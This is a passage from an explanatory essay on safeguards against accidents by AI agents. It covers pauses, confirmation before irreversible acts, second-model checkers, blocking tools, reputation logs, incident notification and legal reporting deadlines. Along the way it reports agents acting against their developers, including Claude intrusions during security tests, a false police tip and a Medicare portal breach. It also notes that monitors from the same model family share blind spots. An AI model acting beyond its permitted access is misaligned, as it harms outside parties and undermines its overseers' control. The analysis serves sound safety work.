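These incidents show agents acting against their developers' wishes and companies disclosing it slowly. The police complained, and Australia set up a taskforce and moved ahead with plans for an AI safety law. None of the incidents shows agents retaliating against each other, and in the four security-test intrusions, a single copy of Claude acted each time and never tried to coordinate with other agents. So we have no value of m for deployed agents, and the chains in the table above remain hypothetical.

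### Safeguards and what they cost

Waiting before retaliating does little harm when little can go wrong in the meantime. If Harrow's agent waits one more week and Avon grabs the stock again, Harrow gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would have gotten by retaliating, whereas an unnecessary feud loses each hospital half a point for every week it lasts. The five-second halt in 2010 suggests that even a short pause can interrupt automated reactions. But the halt applied only to the futures market, and the regulators found that some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, in a few cases for a penny or less. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. A pause has to cover every place where the agents can react and last long enough for someone to learn something new.

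Requiring confirmation before irreversible acts would have stopped the false tip, if the rule had covered any message to an outside party. A list of forbidden acts did not stop it because the list left out ordinary forms. But confirmation takes labor. If 1% of a million daily actions need approval and each approval takes a minute, about 21 people have to spend eight hours a day on approvals alone. Approving every action would take about 2,100 people, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

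A company can have a second model check for errors, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the errors it does not share with the first model and none of the rest. If the models shared no errors, the checker would reduce 1,000 accidents a day to 100. If they shared half, 550 would remain.

Blocking software also avoids the labor. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tool blocked every case in the company's October review, but Anthropic already knew those cases when it tested the tool. Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tool works reliably. This protects outsiders very effectively, but it prevents the company from testing agents on the live web, where customers will use them.

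Shared logs could help agents decide whom to trust. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep meeting new partners and so cannot repay anyone directly. After each meeting, the agent that needed help could publicly report how the other had behaved. If the reports are true, cooperation can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents, as long as the weight they give the next round relative to the present one is at least the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. For example, if an agent loses one point by lending gloves and the borrower gains five, agents must value the next round at least 20% as much as the present one.

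In experiments by Zhu and colleagues with eight language models, public reports increased cooperation, and agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. Agents could also compare suspicious reports with their own experience. But the experiments tested false reports rather than accidental actions, so it is unclear whether an honest agent would recover its reputation after an accident. A public log also shows each accident to more parties, any of whom may respond. The log would be safer if it recorded explanations and repairs next to the original act.

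Searching private logs for past accidents is expensive. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organizations. These figures are unconfirmed.

Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth intrusion. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found no other cases as severe, though a reviewer from the same model family may overlook some of the same things. Two hospitals would need to share much less, perhaps only their orders and delivery confirmations, but even those reveal something about their business.

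Operators can notify each other with almost no effort, but embarrassment and legal risk give companies a reason to wait. A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Norway's rocket notice failed in a similar way in 1995. Operators could agree in advance on a monitored address and require confirmation of receipt. With a thousand accidents a day, software would have to send and sort most of the notices.

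OpenAI has started to fix how its staff report safety issues internally. It introduced a new process in September, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. An outside party cannot get a prompt warning if the staff who find an accident don't know whom to tell.

### Legal deadlines and the speed of agents

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. The hospitals order once a week, so a notice within 72 hours of Avon's duplicated order would reach Harrow before the next Monday, while one after 15 days would come after two more orders. Two agents that exchange a move every minute would make 4,320 exchanges in 72 hours and 21,600 in 15 days. Both deadlines are also much longer than the 13 minutes for which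 the selling program of 2010 had been running when the exchange halted trading.

Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. The table applies them to the Medicare breach as if both laws had covered it and OpenAI had discovered it on August 12, the latest date that fits the timeline.

| Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the breach | 54 |
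| Report due under a 72-hour deadline | 57 |
| Report due under a 15-day deadline | 69 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The stricter deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, but finding the breach took up to 54 days, so faster detection could have saved more time.

The laws also have a different purpose from an accident notice. The reports they require can help a government notice that many agents share a fault, but developers send them to the state, which may not pass the information on to the party an agent has harmed. Avon would have to contact Harrow directly to keep Harrow's agent from retaliating next Monday. California's definition of a critical incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a false police tip or a duplicated order for gloves.
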